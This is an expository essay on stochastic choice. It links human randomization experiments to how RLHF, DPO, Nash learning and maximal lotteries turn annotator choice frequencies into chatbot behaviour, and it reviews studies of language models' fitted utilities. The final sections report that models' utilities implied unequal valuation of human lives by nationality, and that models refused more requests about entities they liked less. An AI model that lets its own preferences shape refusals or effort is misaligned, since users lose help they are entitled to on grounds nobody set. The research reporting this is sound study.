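Adamo and Coricelli, in *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, repeated Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment with 49 students and recorded their mouse movements. 84% of the students varied their choices when the repetitions were far apart, and 65% did when they came in a row. Unlike in the original experiment, 24% also varied their choices on questions with a dominated option when the repetitions were far apart, which looks like error. None did so when the repetitions came in a row.

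According to Adamo and Coricelli, noise makes each choice independent of the last, while a deliberate randomizer keeps a rough count and makes up for earlier choices. They looked for signs of this in the students' mouse movements, where a path that bends towards the other option before reaching the chosen one suggests hesitation. The paths stayed equally curved when the repetitions were far apart, but became much straighter after the first choice when the repetitions came in a row. They conclude that students balanced their choices over time in the first case and carried out a plan in the second.

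The straighter paths fit a plan, but they could also mean that the students recognized the question. The steady curves are even harder to interpret, since someone who reconsiders the same difficult question each time would produce them too. Mouse paths also can't show whether choosing one lottery makes a person more likely to choose the other next time, so researchers have to analyse the order of the choices to find out.

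Even then, independent choices would not rule out deliberate randomization. Suppose Alice wants a mixture of two thirds A and one third B, and one of her three choices, picked at random, will count. She can choose A twice and B once, or she can roll a die before each choice and take A on 1 to 4. Both methods give her A with a probability of two thirds, so if she cares only about the final probabilities, she has no reason to prefer either. A strong tendency to alternate would be more informative, because simple noise doesn't produce it.

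### Randomizing and the probability-first view

The experiments make it hard to argue that all variation is error or changing taste, since some people pay for a coin flip to decide for them, and many vary their choices within seconds and say that they meant to. An agent with a stable ranking that violates expected utility would also behave this way, so the results don't by themselves support Tolpin and Dobkin's view that varied behaviour can be optimal. In the cautious model, for example, Alice's 64% chance of choosing one lottery results from a ranking and a set of utility functions, and is not the basic description of what she wants.

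People used the coin about half as often when it cost 10 pence as when it was free. This also fits a ranking well, because it suggests that they weighed the benefit of randomizing against money. A reward-first theorist can represent this tradeoff by giving up the independence axiom or by adding a bonus to the reward.

The evidence on strength of preference doesn't settle which description is basic either. Utilities estimated from 20 pairs of lotteries predicted how much people's choices would vary on 37 other pairs, which helps the reward-first view. But Debreu used the same relationship in reverse, deriving differences in utility from choice probabilities, so a probability-first theorist would expect it too.

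Choice probabilities also depend on how the experimenter asks, which is a more serious problem for the probability-first view. People who almost always take the better of two bets when they choose once may take it only three quarters of the time when they choose 20 times on one screen. If probabilities are the basic description of preference, one of these frequencies should represent their preference better than the other, but Tolpin and Dobkin's definition doesn't say which. In the Zurich experiment, people's choice frequencies rarely matched the mixtures they asked for when they could name any proportion. A match would have helped Tolpin and Dobkin's case.

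## Training AI systems to match probabilities or to maximize reward

Developers who train a chatbot on human preferences start with data on how often people choose each answer. They then have to decide whether the chatbot should give answers with those same frequencies or always give the most popular one.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward r(y) to each answer *y*, choosing the rewards that make the annotators' pairwise choices most probable under the softmax rule at β = 1. They then train the chatbot to maximize

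average of r(y) − λ · KL(π‖π_ref)

Here π is the distribution of the chatbot's answers, and π_ref is the distribution of a reference model, usually the same chatbot before this stage of training. The penalty keeps the chatbot from drifting toward strange answers that the reward model overrates. Many papers call the penalty weight β, but we use λ because the weight works in the opposite direction to the inverse temperature. The review *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) still describes the procedure in these two steps and treats the second as a perturbed utility model, like the bonus for spreading choices that Fudenberg and colleagues studied.

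### A 60/40 split

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. The fitted reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A chatbot that maximizes reward with no penalty always gives A. With the penalty, the best policy is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp[r(y)/λ]

so the odds of A are the reference model's odds multiplied by 1.5 to the power 1/λ.

| Penalty weight λ | Share of A if the reference gives A 50% of the time | Share of A if the reference gives A 10% of the time |
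|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 86% |
| 0.01 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 0 (no penalty) | 100% | 100% |

The chatbot reproduces the annotators' split only if the penalty weight is 1 and the reference model is neutral between the answers. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, report that developers usually set the weight between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, an 80/20 split among annotators becomes odds of about a million to one in the chatbot's answers. A developer can't work out the right weight from the annotators' choices, because those choices determine only the product of β and the reward scale.

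### The penalized optimum as a posterior

The formula for the best policy has the form of Bayes' rule, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) pointed out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The reference model is the prior, and exp[r(y)/λ] measures how strongly the evidence favours each answer. In the right-hand column of the table, the prior odds of A are 1 to 9. Multiplying them by 1.5 gives posterior odds of 1 to 6, or a probability of 14%. Lowering λ to 0.1 has the same effect as counting the evidence ten times.

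The proof takes one line. If π\* is the policy in the formula and Z is the sum that makes its probabilities add up to 1, then

average of r(y) − λ · KL(π‖π_ref) = λ · ln Z − λ · KL(π‖π\*)

Only the last term depends on the chatbot's policy, and it is zero when π equals π\*. Training with the penalty is therefore equivalent to approximating a whole distribution, as in the planning-as-inference methods that Tolpin and Dobkin started from. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the same equivalence to simulate reinforcement learning for agents that a developer can use but not retrain.

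Direct preference optimization (DPO) applies the formula in reverse. Solving it for the reward gives

r(A) − r(B) = λ · ln[(π(A)/π(B)) / (π_ref(A)/π_ref(B))]

so developers can train on the comparisons directly. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Foundations for Preference Optimization*, show that DPO is one case of a large family of methods, each combining a theory of stochastic choice with a measure of prediction error. In this family, the probability of choosing A over B is an increasing function of a difference in utility, as in Debreu's theory. They also let annotators abstain, which might help with pairs that people find hard to compare.

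DPO and ordinary RLHF have the same optimum for the 60/40 example, although only RLHF uses an explicit reward model. The chatbot's behaviour depends much more on the penalty weight and the reference model than on whether the preference is expressed as a reward or a probability.

### Matching the annotators

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, wanted the chatbot to keep the split. They looked for a term R(π) that, added to the reward, would make the softmax distribution at β = 1 the best policy. The derivation is short:

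1. The developer maximizes Σ πᵢ · [rᵢ + R(πᵢ)], with the probabilities adding up to 1. At the maximum, rᵢ plus the derivative of πR(π) at πᵢ is the same for every answer.
2. Under the softmax rule, rᵢ equals ln πᵢ plus a constant. The derivative of πR(π) must therefore be −ln π plus a constant.
3. Integrating and dividing by π gives R(π) = −ln π + C₁ + C₂/π.
4. The terms with C₁ and C₂ add the same amount to every policy's total, so they don't affect which policy is best.

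The average of −ln π is the entropy, so matching requires an entropy bonus with a weight of exactly 1. This is equivalent to a penalty with a weight of 1 for diverging from a reference model that gives every possible answer the same probability.

Applied literally, this works badly for text, because almost all strings of words are gibberish and the bonus rewards the chatbot for producing them. When Xiao and colleagues trained a small language model this way, its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable each next piece of text is, was 2,344, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. They then limited the bonus to answers to which the reference model assigns a reasonably high probability, and kept the usual penalty for all other answers.

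To test this version, they measured the divergence between the chatbot's and the reward model's preferences on pairs of answers. It fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for the smaller model, but it remained large. The Llama answers also became more than twice as long on average. Because the target was the reward model's distribution, not the annotators', a chatbot that matched it perfectly would reproduce any errors the reward model makes, such as those Xu and colleagues found with duplicate answers.

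The researchers call the opposite outcome preference collapse, in which the chatbot almost completely disregards a minority's preference. An extreme reference model can cause it even if the rewards are perfect. In their Llama test, the reference model's preference between two random answers was often close to 0% or 100%. They suspect length is responsible, since the probability of a text shrinks with every added word.

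Slocum and colleagues deal with the reference model by splitting the penalty into two parts, an entropy bonus with weight α and a separate penalty, with weight λ, for answers that the reference model finds improbable. For two answers, the optimum is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(λ/α) · p(y)^(1/α)

where p(y) is the share of annotators who prefer *y*. With α = 1 and λ = 0.1, a reference model that gives A only 10% of the time now has little influence, and the chatbot gives A 55% of the time. In practice, the researchers got the best results with α somewhere between its usual low value and 1, because quality declined as α rose further.

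### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

Because rewards can't represent circular choices, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers and estimates the probability P(y ≻ y′) that a random person prefers the first. They then look for the policy

π\* = arg max over π of [min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)]

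where P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a random person prefers an answer drawn from π to one drawn from π′. The developer is in effect playing a game against a rival chatbot, and π\* is the policy that does best against the strongest possible rival. If both sides use it, neither can gain by changing, which makes it a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose there are three answers and three types of people. Each type has one strict preference and is indifferent between the other pairs:

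- 30% prefer the second answer to the first.
- 35% prefer the first to the third.
- 35% prefer the third to the second.

If indifferent people choose at random, the second answer beats the first by 65% to 35%, the first beats the third by 67.5% to 32.5%, and the third beats the second by the same margin. A reward maximizer always gives the first answer, which has the best average result. Under Nash learning, the chatbot gives the first two answers 35% of the time each and the third 30%. A slight change in the shares of the types changes these percentages only slightly, but it can make the reward maximizer switch from one answer to another. Nash-MD, the algorithm Munos and colleagues propose, converges to the equilibrium of a version of the game that penalizes departures from the reference model.

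Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, connect this with voting theory. For each pair of answers, let M be the number of voters who prefer the first minus the number who prefer the second. A maximal lottery is a distribution π such that

πᵀMπ′ ≥ 0 for every other distribution π′

A maximal lottery is one that no other lottery beats on average. Nash learning provably gives a maximal lottery if people who are indifferent choose at random.

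In one experiment, researchers trained a language model to name a favourite colour, using preferences from simulated voters. Two of five voters ranked red first, then green, then blue, and the other three ranked blue first, then red, then green. Blue is the majority's favourite, but ordinary RLHF trained the model to say "red" almost every time, because red never comes last and so wins more comparisons overall. When the researchers removed green, RLHF switched to blue. The model trained towards a maximal lottery said "blue" almost every time in both cases. When three voters' rankings formed a cycle, the maximal-lottery model named each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF settled on one arbitrarily.

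A maximal lottery usually involves no chance, despite its name. According to the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), it puts all its probability on an answer that beats every other by majority vote, if there is one. In the 60/40 example, both Nash learning and maximal lotteries therefore always give A. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that this holds however small the majority is. So these methods use choice probabilities, as Tolpin and Dobkin recommend, but don't aim to match them.

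A penalty restores some mixing. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) calls the result a quantal response equilibrium, in which an answer's probability rises exponentially with its chance of beating the rival's answers. In the 60/40 example, A's chance is always 10 percentage points higher than B's. If the reference favors neither answer and the penalty has weight λ, the log-odds of A are 0.1/λ. The chatbot then gives A 52% of the time at λ = 1 and 73% at λ = 0.1. It would match the annotators only at a weight of about 0.25, and a different split would need a different weight. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) proves that even replacing the probabilities in the game with a smooth function of them can't produce exact matching in general.

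Other recent work extends Nash learning. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) gives a new algorithm for finding the equilibrium, and *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies Nash learning to diffusion models, which many image generators use.

Kim and colleagues instead aim to give each answer in proportion to the share of people who like it best. Pairwise data don't determine these shares. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, and B is nobody's favourite. If the halves rank them B, A, C and C, A, B, every pair still splits evenly, but B is the favourite of half the population. Their method therefore works out which shares are compatible with the data and guarantees each group at least some fraction of its share. It also limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences.

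### Facts, safety and taste

The case for matching depends on why the annotators disagree. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Nathan Lambert contrasts asking which of two poems about an optimistic goldfish is better with asking who is president of the United States. The second question has a right answer, and a chatbot shouldn't get it wrong 40% of the time because 40% of annotators did.

Suppose each annotator independently picks the right answer to a factual question 60% of the time. A chatbot that matches their choice probabilities is also right 60% of the time, while the majority of 101 such annotators is right about 98% of the time. Matching is even worse on questions of safety. If 60% of annotators prefer that a chatbot refuse to give instructions for making a weapon, a chatbot that matches them gives the instructions to 40% of the people who ask.

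Xiao and colleagues accept this, and want matching only for prompts that have no single correct answer. Slocum and colleagues also accept that favouring the majority can remove noise. In the data they used, annotators disagreed 37% of the time, and much of this may be random error. If all the disagreement were random error, and every annotator were equally error-prone, each would pick the worse answer about 25% of the time, and a chatbot that matched their choices would do the same.

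Maximizing doesn't correct errors that annotators share, however. If 60% of them believe the same myth, a model that maximizes reward will always repeat it. The developer then needs other evidence about which answer is right.

On matters of taste, a 60/40 split may be worth preserving, even though matching it pleases fewer people when each sees only one answer. If 60% of users like A and 40% like B, a chatbot that always gives A pleases 60% of them, while one that chooses at random in those proportions pleases 52% (0.6² + 0.4²). Asking users which they like would please everyone. Matching does better if users see several answers. With two independent draws, 76% see one they like.

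A better argument for matching probabilities is that a chatbot with millions of users could otherwise make minority views harder to find. Slocum and colleagues give the example of an imagined population that splits 55, 20, 15 and 10 percent over which of four policies would best reduce income inequality. Another better argument is that variety helps when someone can check the results. In a second example, 60% of the preferred solutions to geometry problems use one technique and 40% use another. If a hard problem needs the second technique, a chatbot that uses it 40% of the time will almost certainly try it within ten attempts. A chatbot that uses it 2% of the time has only an 18% chance of doing so.

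A developer can make different choices for different prompts. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) distinguishes building preferences into a model from applying them afterwards by generating several candidates and selecting among them. If a neutral model generates four answers and a scorer picks A whenever it appears, users get A 94% of the time. The developer can use the scorer for factual questions and turn it off for poems.

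### Language models as choosers

Researchers can also treat a language model as the agent and ask which representation fits its choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results, then fitted Thurstone's model, which gives each outcome a mean utility and a variance.

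Larger models were more consistent. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a circle, whereas coin flips would produce circles in 25%. Larger models' utilities for lotteries were also closer to the average utility of the prizes. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

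GPT-4o's fitted utilities implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. This ratio depends on the assumption that utility rises with the logarithm of the number of lives, which can turn a small difference in utility into a large ratio. If both countries' curves have slope *a*, a tenfold exchange rate corresponds to a utility gap of 2.3*a*. This gap is small for a model whose choices barely depend on the number of lives, because *a* is small.

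In *Model AI decision-making through Markov chains, not utility functions*, Nottingham doubts that utilities are a useful description, after spending a year trying to extract them. Nottingham cites Daniel Paleka's distinction between strong preferences, which persist when the context and wording change, and weak ones, which are "statistical tendencies that show up when averaged across many trials" and can flip under different conditions. Nottingham suggests describing a model by its probabilities of moving from each state to the next. A random utility model already allows for random output, so the dependence on context is the stronger objection. But a list of transition probabilities, like any list of choice probabilities, gives little help with a state nobody has tested.

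Averaging over both orders of the options can also hide what a model is doing, because a model that always picks the first option will appear exactly indifferent. A language model's choice probabilities depend on a setting that its user controls. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which studies how the method of questioning affects the difference between stated and revealed preferences, always takes the model's most probable output. Under this setting, a 55% preference becomes 100%. Neither figure is obviously the model's basic preference.

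The newest measurements give mixed evidence on whether utilities describe models' choices. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven models in four domains and predicted new choices with an average accuracy of 94%. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) used a harder test, in which models chose between a fixed alternative and each option in a graded series. For example, a model should choose an option more often as the amount of human happiness in it increases, but for some models the frequency went up and down. Tests on random triples of outcomes may miss such failures because the outcomes are usually far apart.

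Two studies seem to conflict on how much a prompt's wording affects a model's preferences. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B 63,000 times which of two countries it preferred, in settings such as a news article or a Reddit post, then repeated the experiment with paraphrased prompts. Paraphrasing had far less effect than changing the setting. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) used 50 prompts to study preferences among names, numbers and cities, and found that the choice of prompt could activate or suppress each preference. The results may differ because the paraphrases kept the meaning the same, while the 50 prompts used verbs and nouns from different domains.

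If a model's ranking depends on the context, one ranking plus noise is the wrong description, but several rankings might work. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds that several rankings predict a model's repeated choices better than one does. This corresponds to explaining Alice's 55% by changes in her taste. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* finds, in each of two models, a direction in the internal activity that tracks which task the model will choose, even as its preferences shift between prompts. Such a direction is closer to a utility that varies with context than to a list of probabilities.

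Fitted utilities predict a model's behavior less well when the model isn't asked to choose. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026) tested five models whose preferences were consistent across two methods of questioning. According to a summary by AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, all five gave donation advice in line with their preferences and refused more requests concerning entities they liked less. But on a question-answering test, only two were more accurate when the work benefited an entity they preferred, and by less than one percentage point. One showed the opposite effect and two showed none. On longer tasks, no model showed a significant effect. If the models pursued these utilities as general goals, their preferences should have affected their effort as well as their advice.
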